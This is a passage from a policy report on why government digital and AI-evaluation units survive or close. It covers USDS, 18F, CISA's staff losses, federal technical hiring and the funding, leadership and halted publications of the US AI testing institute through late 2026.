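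| USDS | Relief money closed to new commitments in September 2024 | Left office in 2017 | Some agency technology chiefs felt bypassed | In-house teams at several agencies |
| 18F | Permanent fund, but years of losses | Left GSA in 2015 | Auditors, contractors and technology chiefs | Code, guides and client staff |
| OTA | Congress withdrew a yearly appropriation | Lost its majority in Congress in 1994 | Accusations of duplication and bias | Congress rejected a transfer of staff |

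Of the possible causes, expired funding explains the least about what happened to these units. The Canadian government renewed its unit's funding after the first round ended. 18F closed even though it had a permanent source of money. OTA did close for lack of money, but only because legislators chose to stop funding that they had renewed every year for two decades. USDS is the closest fit, since its conversion came less than four months after the deadline for its relief money. But the government kept the office and gave it a new purpose, whereas a government short of funds would have shrunk it or let it lapse.

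Losing a sponsor matters more, though the timing doesn't fit a simple version of the theory. Tangherlini left GSA in 2015 and Obama left office in January 2017, when Republicans took both the presidency and Congress. In Lewis's statistics, that combination is the most dangerous for an agency created under the other party, yet both American digital units survived it. The same combination returned in January 2025, and within six weeks one unit had closed and the other had become a different kind of organization. The difference was the new leaders' attitude, since those in 2017 had found the units useful or left them alone. Losing a sponsor seems to remove a unit's protection, but the unit can still last a long time until someone with power wants it gone.

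That also explains why an optimistic forecast looked reasonable at the time. In 2018, Apolitical's *Digital service teams end of beginning* argued that digital service teams no longer had to justify their existence because they had earned enough political capital to continue. This fairly described the American units for the next six years.

Conflict with departments was common. In *Digital Service Programs*, GAO counted 32 projects that 18F had carried out for 18 agencies and 13 that USDS had carried out for 11, and urged both units to coordinate better with the officials in charge of each agency's technology. Global Government Forum's *Digital units* describes a meeting where digital leaders from 16 countries discussed the same problem, and one wondered whether central teams had taken too much control. In *Digital Service Teams*, Mergel interviewed leaders and users of such teams in the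 United States and abroad, and treated creating a start-up culture inside government as a separate difficulty.

None of this shows that conflict closed a unit. The departments that 18F served did not ask for its abolition, and most of those surveyed in 2016 had been satisfied. Conflict probably harms a unit indirectly, by leaving it with few defenders. Tangherlini recalled after the closure that 18F had been popular with agencies but "annoying to the contracting community". Its supporters were project managers scattered across the government, who had much less influence than a minister or a committee chair.

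Overlap between units gives opponents an argument against them. Duplication was the main charge against OTA in 1995, and legislators raised it again over 18F and USDS in 2016. GAO's *Digital Service Programs Need to Consistently Coordinate on Developing Guidance for Agencies* (2021) found that the two coordinated well on projects and recruitment but had issued guidance with similar content on the same subjects. AI testing could attract the same complaint if Congress passed the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, which would create a second federal testing programme.

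The explanation that success spreads skills across government fits GDS best. It is also the only one of the four under which a weaker central unit might be good news, because the government as a whole keeps the expertise. In the United States, the spread was partly due to policy. The White House budget office required agencies to set up their own digital teams, according to GAO's June 2016 testimony to Congress. But those teams did not protect the centre, and an order that removes staff across the whole government can also remove theirs.

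AI evaluation would be harder to spread in this way. Every large department runs websites and can keep a team of designers busy, but few have enough work for a team that tests advanced models. The work also depends on computing power, security clearances and agreements with developers, which are easier to hold in one place. An AI institute is therefore less likely than GDS to make itself redundant by succeeding, and its closure would leave fewer skilled people elsewhere in government. Such an institute looks more like OTA, whose specialists had no obvious institution to move to after Congress rejected the transfer.

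### The units that nobody writes about

Researchers and journalists mostly choose units that were influential, controversial or abruptly closed. They return to the same few units and often rely on the same few sources. In *Dynamic Capabilities of the Public Sector*, for example, Kattel (2022) returns to GDS as one of three cases, all chosen for their influence, and thanks Mike Bracken, among others, for interviews.

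Case histories can overstate how often units close if writers cover closures more than survivors. Suppose that governments open 40 units and 10 of them close within ten years. If writers cover eight of the closures but only six of the 30 survivors, 57% of the units in the published histories will have closed, compared with 25% of all units. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because a unit that runs out of money after 18 months may never become well known enough for anyone to study. Without a full register of units, nobody can tell which bias is larger.

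These histories are more useful for ruling out explanations than for estimating risk. A single case can show that a unit may close despite having a permanent fund or a statute, or that it may outlast an initial three-year budget, but even many famous cases can't show how often either happens. The in-house teams at Veterans Affairs, Medicare and Social Security would be a better guide to whether expertise lasts, because they belong to permanent departments and do routine work. However, they have received far less attention than the central unit that helped start them.

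## Personnel records and surveys on technical hiring in government

About one in twelve US federal employees leaves in an ordinary year. Pew Research Center (2026) counts 192,562 departures and 263,433 hires in 2024 in a workforce of about 2.3 million, an exit rate of 8.4%. The staffing model described earlier uses 15%. At the federal rate, a team of 50 would need about four recruits a year to stay the same size, compared with seven or eight in the model.

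AI evaluators probably leave government faster than the average federal employee, because AI companies are trying to hire them and are not trying to hire most federal employees, such as nurses, park rangers and border officers. The exact departure rate for AI specialists is hard to calculate because agencies file them under broader job titles, such as computer scientist or management analyst.

In 2025 the exit rate nearly doubled, to 15.9%, as the Trump administration set out to shrink the workforce. Departures rose by about 156,000 compared with 2024, and hires fell by about 147,000. Reduced hiring therefore lowered staff numbers almost as much as the extra departures did, though it attracted far less attention.

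Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026) reports that 19,519 people in computing, data and telecommunications jobs left between 20 January and 31 December 2025. The net loss was 17,228, so agencies hired about 2,300 people. Only about 450 of the departures were redundancies. Many others retired, resigned or accepted "deferred resignation", an offer of several months' paid leave in return for going. Former staff dispute that these exits were voluntary, and some say managers threatened them with redundancy if they refused.

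The losses also affected how agencies supervise their own AI. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a person in charge of each AI task "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted to let AI agents work alone, with few privileges and continuous monitoring, but that would still require people who could tell when the monitoring had failed.

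The federal workforce is also short of young people. Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* puts the share of staff under 30 at 7.9% in January 2026, down from 8.9% in September 2024. The share in the whole US labour force is 19.4%. The Partnership thinks the dismissal of probationary employees probably contributed to the fall. Newhouse's *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, set a goal for at least 33% of external recruits to be early in their careers.

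Britain has trouble filling technical posts too. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that about half of the digital and data posts the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. In a National Audit Office survey in autumn 2023, about 70% of public bodies named skills as a barrier to adopting AI. Both findings concern digital work in general, and the UK institute may find hiring easier because it can pay a large technical allowance.

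### Pay, delays and what attracts applicants

The ordinary US federal pay scale had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025. Leading AI companies advertise base pay starting at about $241,000 in their European offices, nearly a quarter more. They usually pay more in the United States and add shares. At the midpoints of the salary ranges given earlier, the European offices pay about 2.2 times as much as the UK institute and four times as much as the EU AI Office.

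American agencies can narrow the pay gap with the private sector by using several incentives that don't need central approval. They need OPM's permission for the special pay rates and "critical pay" that would help most, according to its *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence*. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force, which the White House convened, conceded in its report to President Biden, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), that the government "cannot match private sector compensation" for technical roles.

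Slow hiring makes low pay harder to overcome, because a candidate may have to turn down a firm offer while waiting for a government one. GAO took about 103 days on average to fill its most important jobs in the 2024 financial year, according to Government Executive (2026). Security clearance can add to the wait.

In the month after Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which launched a hiring drive, applications to the government's technology programmes for AI work rose by an average of 288%. During the drive, the US Digital Service attracted 3,109 new applicants, 507 of whom had AI or related skills. It hired 23 technologists. At that stage the government lacked completed hires rather than interested applicants, though many of those who applied may not have been good enough.

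The order may not explain the whole rise in applications. Officials launched a recruitment website and contacted potential applicants at the same time, and the task force noted that companies were cutting jobs in online trust and safety. Comparing applications before and after the order cannot separate its effect from these other influences.

Experiments that vary job offers at random can show what attracts applicants, but the best-known ones tested nontechnical jobs. When Mexico's government recruited community development workers in 2011, the economists Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi had some places advertise 5,000 pesos a month and others 3,750. The higher salary attracted more able applicants, who were no less committed to public service. In Chattanooga, Tennessee, Elizabeth Linos sent potential police recruits postcards with different messages. Messages about the challenge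 of the job or a long-term career made people about three times as likely to apply, while a message about serving the community had little effect.

The Chattanooga result is a reason to doubt that appeals to public duty, which featured heavily in the 2023 drive, are enough on their own. It also suggests that a long career is one of the more effective selling points, and a two-year post can't offer one. But nobody in either experiment was choosing between a government salary and an AI company's, and engineers might respond differently.

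### US hiring routes and when each ends

Most federal civil servants belong to the competitive service, where agencies normally rate and rank applicants under common rules. The excepted service covers jobs outside those rules. Agencies can recruit AI specialists into either, and the choice affects how fast they can hire and how long those specialists can stay.

Direct hire lets an agency fill certain competitive-service jobs without rating and ranking applicants. OPM's *Direct Hire Authority* explains that direct hire cannot cover the excepted service, because Congress placed it in the law on competitive examinations. After the 2023 order, OPM allowed direct hire for AI posts in six occupations, and agencies used it for about 30% of their AI job adverts. Direct hire makes hiring faster but does not determine how long the job lasts.

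| Route | Whom it brings in | When the post ends |
|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | Applicants for competitive-service jobs in shortage fields | Never, if the post is permanent; otherwise on its fixed date |
| Excepted appointment under the 2023 order | Temporary staff for urgent AI work | After four years at most |
| Term appointment | Staff for a project or other work with a limited life | On a fixed date, normally within four years |
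| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, other governments and some non-profits | After two years, or four with an extension |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | Senior technologists | After about a year |
| US Digital Corps | Technologists early in their careers | After two years, followed by a permanent federal job |
| Externally funded fellowship | People whom a sponsor selects and pays | When the placement or the sponsor's money ends |

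Permanent recruits also have less job security at first. New employees generally spend one or two years on probation or in a similar trial period, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). When the new administration began mass dismissals in February 2025, everyone with a two-year period who had joined after the October 2023 order was still in it, as was everyone with a one-year period who had joined in the previous 12 months.

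The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 provides the main American form of secondment. It lets an agency borrow a computer scientist from a university, for example, but not from a company. The agency and the home employer agree how to split the salary, and either may pay all of it.

### Fellowships paid for by outside bodies

Private organisations have long paid for experts to work in government. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a newer non-profit, places specialists in AI and other emerging technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks.

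In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon's AI fellows, funded by the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, were working in offices that were helping to write AI policy. Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main funder, had invested in the AI company Anthropic. Critics objected that the foundation held strong views about which AI risks mattered most, and that the resulting rules could favour companies with ties to its funder.

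Defenders of sponsored fellowships reply that the host office chooses the fellow, sets the work and applies its own ethics rules, while the sponsor has no say in the fellow's policy advice. Without a fellow, an office that cannot afford a specialist may depend on lobbyists for technical explanations. The host office's control answers the charge that sponsors give fellows orders, but it does not fully address the concern about selection, because a sponsor can still influence the advice an office gets by deciding whom to train and put forward. Public disclosure and a wider range of sponsors would reduce this problem.

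These fellowships also do not add a position to the host's budget, so when the sponsor stops paying, the host must cover the full salary or lose the person.

### The AI specialists hired after October 2023

Under the October 2023 executive order, agencies directly hired more than 150 people for AI and related work by the end of March 2024. The Presidential Innovation Fellows program added 21 people, and the US Digital Service added one. By late July, the White House had counted more than 200 hires, according to Government Executive (2024). Agencies other than the Defense Department planned to hire more than 500 additional people by September 2025 and said they needed over 350 beyond those.

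Angelica Quirarte, who worked on the hiring drive, estimated in April 2025 that she had helped recruit about 250 AI experts and that about 10% of them, or roughly 25, still worked for the federal government (Bennett, 2025, *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*). Several other former officials said that the Trump administration had pushed out most of the cohort. They attributed much of the loss to dismissals of staff on probation or term appointments, and the rest partly to the takeover of the US Digital Service and the closure of 18F.

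Ordinary turnover cannot account for losses of this size. If 15% of the cohort had left each year, about 196 of the 250 would have remained after 18 months. Expired posts also explain few of the departures. Of the fixed-term programmes, only the Presidential Innovation Fellowships were short enough to have ended by then, and only 21 fellows had joined early enough to finish. Some agencies may have offered other short contracts, but the timing of the losses points to the political change.

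The 10% figure is one recruiter's estimate, made after she had resigned, and it may be too low. The US Digital Corps planned to hire 52 AI and related specialists for two years, starting in the summer of 2024. In July 2026 it graduated its largest class yet (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). Those graduates would have started in mid-2024. If Quirarte's cohort of 250 included the 2024 fellows and most of them finished, more than a tenth of the cohort must have kept their jobs through the dismissals.

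On 3 April 2025, soon after the dismissals, Trump's budget director told agencies to recruit people with experience designing and running AI systems. Deirdre Mulligan, who had led Biden's national AI office, predicted that many would now hesitate to work in government. Scott Kupor, the head of OPM, later said that the layoffs had "unequivocally" not hurt recruitment.

### Tech Force

OPM launched Tech Force in December 2025 to hire about 1,000 early-career technologists into government for two years each. It had received 6,000 applications by early February. The first recruit did not start work until May, according to WTOP's *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (2026).

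FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports the progress since then. In May, agencies had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started work. About 60 were working in June and about 500 by 17 November, half the original goal of 1,000. OPM expects to reach that goal. At the average pace between June and November, close to 90 a month, it would do so around May 2027.

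In May, 200 people had been hired but only 10 were at work, which suggests that the long delays came after selection as well as before it. The Energy Department's technology chief complained in June that bringing recruits on board took too long even when Tech Force supplied the candidates. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approval programme for cloud services, wrote in a post in August that the legal preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult. His agency temporarily placed him on leave after the post.

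Five hundred recruits would offset about 3% of the government's net loss of technical staff in 2025. They are also mostly beginners, while the people who left included experienced specialists.

Nobody yet knows how many Tech Force fellows will stay, because the first two-year posts end in May 2028. If everyone left after two years, OPM would have to recruit 500 people a year to keep 1,000 in place. A House bill of November 2026 would give such fellows a faster route to permanent jobs, according to *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026). The Digital Corps has offered a permanent job at the end of its fellowship since before Tech Force existed, so OPM could compare how many people from each programme are still in government a year after their fellowships end.

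### CISA lost staff despite a regular budget

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had advantages that many AI teams lack. Congress created it by statute in 2018 and funds it through regular appropriations. Its work overlaps with AI oversight. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that CISA runs red teams that simulate cyberattacks and is helping to build a classified system for deciding which AI models need government scrutiny.

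CISA nevertheless lost nearly 1,000 people, about a third of its workforce, by mid-2025, including probationary red team members who were dismissed. The cuts had a political background. *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) reported that the White House was still angry about what it saw as the agency's part in suppressing conservative views. In *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), Axios cited a source who said Trump associated CISA with its former director's statement that the 2020 election had been secure.

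This loss is not visible in staff figures for the parent department, the Department of Homeland Security. Its staff shrank by less than 1% during 2025 because it hired more than 25,000 people, many of them for border and immigration work. The department's money and exemptions from the hiring freeze did not protect its cyber agency, which the president distrusted.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, told staff in a November 2025 memo that about 40% of posts in key areas were vacant. The publication also reported that he later told legislators CISA's attrition rate in 2025 had been below the government average. That claim is hard to reconcile with CISA's loss of a third of its staff, since GAO found that departures equaled 17.6% of the workforce across 22 large agencies. He may have counted only some kinds of departure.

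CISA has been slow to rebuild its staff. Its new acting director, Nick Andersen, announced plans in March 2026 to hire more than 300 people, although the president's budget for the following year proposed cutting as many as 766 posts. In September, about 250 recruits were still waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Even if all of them start, they will replace only about a quarter of the people who left, more than a year after those departures.

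New staff may not replace the knowledge CISA lost when staff left. Greig (2026) reports in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that the departures included David Stern, the driving force behind a programme that warned organisations about ransomware attacks. In August 2026 a group of House Democrats asked GAO to examine how the cuts had affected CISA's work, noting that little was known about how the agency had replaced departing staff's knowledge.

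### Separating the causes

GAO's records of how people left the 22 agencies put an upper limit on how many departures in 2025 could have been due to an end date.

| How staff left | Number | Share of departures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retirements and resignations | 172,527 | 45.7% |
| Deferred resignation | 128,589 | 34.0% |
| Other dismissals, including expired temporary appointments | 39,848 | 10.5% |
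| Early retirement linked to job cuts or reorganisation | 10,243 | 2.7% |
| Dismissal during probation or a trial period | 6,697 | 1.8% |
| Redundancy | 6,331 | 1.7% |
| Other | 13,487 | 3.6% |

End dates caused at most 10.5% of the departures, and probably far fewer. That 10.5% also includes people dismissed for poor performance or misconduct, and many of the expired appointments were probably seasonal jobs. The figures cover all occupations, so the share among technical staff could be higher or lower.

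Deferred resignations, early retirements, probationary dismissals and redundancies total about 152,000. Pew's data show that departures rose by a similar number, 156,000, between 2024 and 2025, which supports the view that political decisions caused most of the increase. The comparison is inexact because the two counts cover different sets of agencies and some people who took the offers would have left anyway. The administration made these cuts without congressional approval, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration's Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*, so a programme could keep its appropriation and still lose staff.

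The effect of pay is much harder to isolate, because personnel records show that someone resigned but not whether a company had offered them a higher salary. Low pay probably accounts for some of the 172,527 ordinary departures and deters people from applying. Hiring rules mainly affect replacement, and they have helped keep CISA's posts empty after staff left for other reasons.

These causes can also reinforce one another. Staff on probation made up a tiny share of the government's total losses, but their dismissal badly damaged the AI cohort because almost everyone in it was new. Similarly, most term appointments had not yet expired, but the people who held them had weaker protection when the administration looked for jobs to cut.

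Permanent status may offer less protection in future. According to OPM, a rule that took effect on 9 March 2026 created Schedule Policy/Career, a new category of the excepted service for career staff who help to make or advocate policy. Agencies can dismiss them more easily than other career employees. The category could plausibly include an evaluator who briefs senior officials on what to do about test results, though it might not include one who only runs the tests.

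## The United States AI testing institute, 2023 to 2026

When the federal job cuts of 2025 began, most of the US institute's staff were still in their probationary period. For two years, about a third of the institute's money came from a loan. Its history is the closest so far to a test of what happens to an AI oversight body when temporary funding runs out, although political decisions disrupted the institute well before the loan was due to end.

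The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in late 2023 and placed it in NIST. Donald Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025, but this did not abolish the institute (Meyer 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus to national security risks and foreign AI. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI.

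No statute establishes the institute, so the government could make both changes without a vote in Congress. In June 2026, a House committee approved a bill that would establish the institute in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### The money, year by year

The US fiscal year runs from October to September and is named for the year in which it ends. The table is based on the assumption that the institute received the loan in two equal parts.

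| Financial year | Appropriation | Loan | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million | None | $10 million |
| 2025 | About the same, under a year-long stopgap law | $5 million | $15 million |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| 2027, so far | Existing rate, under a short stopgap law | Due to have ended | $10 million a year |

The statement that legislators attached to the 2026 law guaranteed a minimum for NIST's AI research as a whole but set only a maximum for the institute. Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service, quotes it as reserving "no less than $55,000,000" for the research and "up to $10,000,000" for the institute. NIST seems to have used the full $10 million, since its budget office gives the institute's starting point for 2027 as $11 million.

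The money also came late, and a team can hardly promise anyone a job before it knows its budget. Trump signed the 2026 funding law on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the financial year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

### The loan from the Technology Modernization Fund

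Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund in 2017 to help agencies replace old computer systems. GSA runs it, and a board of government technology officials chooses the projects. An agency normally receives the money in instalments and repays it within five years so the fund can lend it again. The pandemic-relief law that gave the US Digital Service its $200 million in 2021 also gave this fund $1 billion. GSA and the White House budget office then relaxed the repayment rules, and some agencies had to repay only part of what they received.

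The 2017 law allowed the fund to take on new projects until 12 December 2025. After that, it could pay only for projects already under way, so a second loan to the institute would depend on Congress extending the date.

The $10 million loan was officially meant to develop ways of testing AI models so that federal agencies could adopt AI securely, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants a larger budget for the testing institute. That purpose is narrower than the testing institute's current remit, but IFP counts the loan as part of its budget because the work overlaps.

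NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* only partly confirms the loan. It records a transfer of $4.3 million from GSA for "IT modernization" in 2025, which may have been the first instalment, but it does not name the fund and lists no such transfer for 2026. The $15 million total for 2026 therefore relies on outside sources such as IFP.

IFP's cost model gives an idea of how many staff the loan could support. It puts the full annual cost of an employee at about $350,000, then adds 10% for other overheads and a further 18% for contracts, grants and computing power, for a total of roughly $454,000 per person (350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18). At that rate, $15 million a year supports 33 people and $10 million supports 22. NIST's plans imply a similar cost, since it wants $16.1 million for 34 new posts, or about $472,000 each.

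The institute could therefore lose about 11 people, a third of its team, when the loan ends. The loss would be smaller if the institute had spent the loan on software or contractors. It could be larger if NIST has to repay the loan. Repaying the full $10 million over five years out of the institute's appropriation would leave $8 million a year, enough for about 18 people. The actual repayment terms may be much easier, and NIST could repay the money from another part of its budget.

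IFP suggests several ways to fill the gap without waiting for Congress. NIST could shift money from its other research, about 70% of which IFP considers flexible. The Commerce Department could use its fund for one-off expenses, which is typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Other agencies could buy evaluations from the institute or lend it staff.

Most of these options would replace one temporary source of funding with another, and IFP itself calls selling evaluations and borrowing staff "piecemeal solutions". 18F's losses show how hard it is to fund a technical team by charging other agencies. Shifting money within NIST could last longer, but the money would have to come from NIST's laboratories, which face cuts of their own.

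### The 2027 budget

In April 2026, the administration asked Congress to raise the institute's budget from $11 million to $27 million. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing, $11 million of the increase would pay for tests of American and foreign AI systems. The other $5 million would pay for research on frontier models and for publishing evaluations of them. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the new total as $28 million, apparently because it adds the whole $17 million increase in NIST's AI budget to the institute's $11 million, including about $0.9 million that only covers inflation.

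The administration proposed to expand only NIST's AI programme while cutting the agency's total budget to $854 million, 28% below the 2026 level even excluding the local projects that legislators had added that year. The institute was thus a clear priority, but its parent agency would have less to share with it.

The House Appropriations Committee (2026) offered much less. In its report on the 2027 spending bill, it provided "up to $15,000,000" and told NIST to run a grant programme on the security and location of AI chips from the same sum. That ceiling matches the institute's 2026 funding, including the loan. The House plan would therefore have usefully replaced temporary money with ordinary money, but the chip grants would have left less for testing than before.

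In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation sent House appropriators a letter from 26 organisations, including universities, software companies and IFP, asking them to increase funding for NIST's AI work (ARI 2026). ABC News reported that OpenAI has also asked for more money for the institute. Neither appeal had led to a larger budget by early December.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still releasing bills for the 2027 financial year on 12 November, six weeks after the year began. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among several research fields that the bill supports at NIST and other science agencies.

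Congress has enacted only the stopgap that expires on 11 December 2026. It keeps agencies at existing funding levels (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate committee, told reporters in November that nobody was talking about finishing the annual bills and that he expected another stopgap until February or March. The White House has reportedly suggested 31 March. On 3 December the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards combining a new stopgap with the annual defence policy bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*).

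The possible outcomes for 2027 differ widely in the size of team they would support, at IFP's cost per person.

| Outcome for 2027 | Money for the year | People it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Existing appropriation without the loan | $10 million | 22 |
| House committee's ceiling, before chip grants | $15 million | 33 |
| The administration's request | $27 million | 59 |

If a new stopgap ran to 31 March, half of the financial year would pass at the old funding rate. NIST counts its 34 proposed recruits as the equivalent of 25 full-time workers in 2027, so it expects them to work about three-quarters of the year on average, starting around January. That start date now looks optimistic, because stopgap laws normally prevent agencies from starting new activities, and recruits can wait a long time even after an agency has chosen them, as they did at CISA and Tech Force.

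### Staff and directors

In February 2025 the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure. Two weeks later, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 probationary employees from NIST's staff of roughly 3,400. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the organisation was new, and Meyer warned that the cuts might end it.

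Those reports described a plan, and it is unclear how many people NIST dismissed in the end. Its budget tables point to smaller losses, at least in research. Between 2025 and 2026, the number of posts in NIST's main research account fell by about 8%, from 2,675 to 2,450. The group of programmes that includes AI lost 12 of its 385 posts.

However, these figures cannot show how many evaluators lost their jobs. They count posts rather than people, so they would miss a dismissed evaluator whose post NIST kept open, but include a post that NIST abolished after a retirement. They also leave out NIST's semiconductor programme, which had many staff on probation.

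The institute survived the cuts and kept testing models. The administration had put staff jobs at risk in February 2025, but by July it was relying on the same staff for a long list of new tasks in its AI Action Plan.

Hiring since then seems to have been modest. Not counting the new money, NIST expected its 93 AI posts to provide the equivalent of 82 full-time workers in 2026 and 86 in 2027. The rise comes from counting a full year's work from posts that NIST planned to fill during 2026. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so the institute itself probably grew by only a few people.

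Its leadership has been less stable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed them within days. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over the same month and resigned in July. Arvind Raman, who had been sworn in as director of NIST on 30 June, became acting head. He still held both jobs in November.

A Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that Raman had spent several weeks reviewing candidates. If so, Fall's exit may not reflect a dispute. But the official gave this explanation only after Fall resigned. The department expected at the time to name a successor within weeks but had not done so by early November. Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* reports that the department confirmed the departure without explaining it.

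Evaluators can keep running tests while the director's post is vacant. But the vacancy probably makes evaluators harder to recruit, since candidates can't know what a new director will want, and it leaves the institute without a full-time advocate during a budget negotiation.

### Evaluations and the halt to publication

In late 2024 the institute published results from tests it ran with its British counterpart on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Under Trump it focused more on Chinese AI. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found shortcomings and security risks in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and on 1 May 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

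A month later the administration changed how the government would handle such findings. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to set up a classified process for measuring how good advanced models are at cyberattacks. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had reined in the institute because of growing national security concerns. Other reports said that the institute had been ordered to stop publishing its findings.

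There is a reasonable case for secrecy. A detailed report on which model is best at breaking into networks and which safeguards fail could help attackers as well as defenders. The government may also combine test results with intelligence it cannot release.

In a letter published on 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let the institute publish "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that its reports helped companies avoid unsafe Chinese models and that outside researchers could build on them. The government could accommodate both secrecy and openness by publishing reports on models that anyone can already download, such as DeepSeek's, and classifying reports on unreleased American models, which would reveal more. By August, according to ABC News, Congress was asking why the reports had stopped.

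The halt also contradicts the administration's own budget. Its April request included money for publishing evaluations, and it has not withdrawn that request.

Some results have still reached the public through a partner. On 28 October, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry test that came from a joint research agreement announced in February 2025, the month of the reported dismissals. The government chose the subject. The test has 600 questions whose answers could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Scale ran it on about 30 leading models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best got about 67% right. FedScoop reported that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

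This work is useful, and the partnership gives the institute access to skills it might not be able to hire. But the partnership took 20 months to produce one public test, and Scale told FedScoop it could not discuss what else it was doing with the institute. Scale has offered to repeat the exercise in any field the government wants, which would produce more tests without adding government evaluators.

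The institute may still be influential even though it has stopped publishing reports. In July Johnson wrote that the White House had made it one of the main ways to determine which new models are much more capable than existing ones. Its work may therefore have become more useful to a few officials but less useful to everyone else.

### Closer ties to the White House

In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The following month ABC News reported that officials at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Their account fits a Reuters report of a plan to transfer three senior people from the institute to the White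 House.

The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. Its statement described the new force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers, and promised continued American leadership. The administration has therefore given no public reason for changing whom the staff answer to. One obvious possibility is that officials who must react to a dangerous new model want its test results quickly.

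Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. The risk is greater because Trump asked the companies in September to do "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not explained how it will check that they do. If the institute found that a company had broken its promises, the report would now go first to the office that chose to rely on those promises.

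Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The 2027 budget request gives this view some support, since the administration tried to more than double the institute's budget while cutting most of NIST. But it made that request in April, before the reported change in who oversees the institute, so the institute won White House backing without answering to the White House. Congress also decides the final amount, and the House committee offered little more than half of what the administration requested.

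The White House's next chance to fund the institute is the new stopgap spending bill, to which it wants to attach extra money for some programmes. Trapnell names defence, the Golden Dome missile shield and wildfires among the requests. If the institute is also among them, that would be better evidence that being close to the White House helps it get funding.

Closeness to the president also carries a later risk, since agencies tend to be in more danger once the president who founded them has left office. If the institute becomes known as part of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, the next president could see it as Trump's project, even though it began under Biden.

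### The institute on the four measures

The table scores the institute just before Trump took office, just before the halt to publication, and in early December 2026.

| Measure | January 2025 | May 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Secure for the moment: open under its first name | Continuing, with a new name and a remit centred on national security | Continuing, with a third name and informal ties to a White House office |
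| Budget | About $15 million a year, a third of it borrowed | About $15 million a year, a third of it borrowed | Probably down to about $10 million a year, with no increase enacted |
| Skilled staff | Growing, but mostly on probation | Reduced by an unknown number, but able to test leading models | Weaker after further departures, with no permanent head |
| Useful output | Published tests of leading models | More than 40 evaluations completed, some of them public | Public reports halted; value to officials unknown |

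The organisation has lasted best. Its budget probably fell, though NIST could have saved some of the loan for later or moved money from elsewhere.

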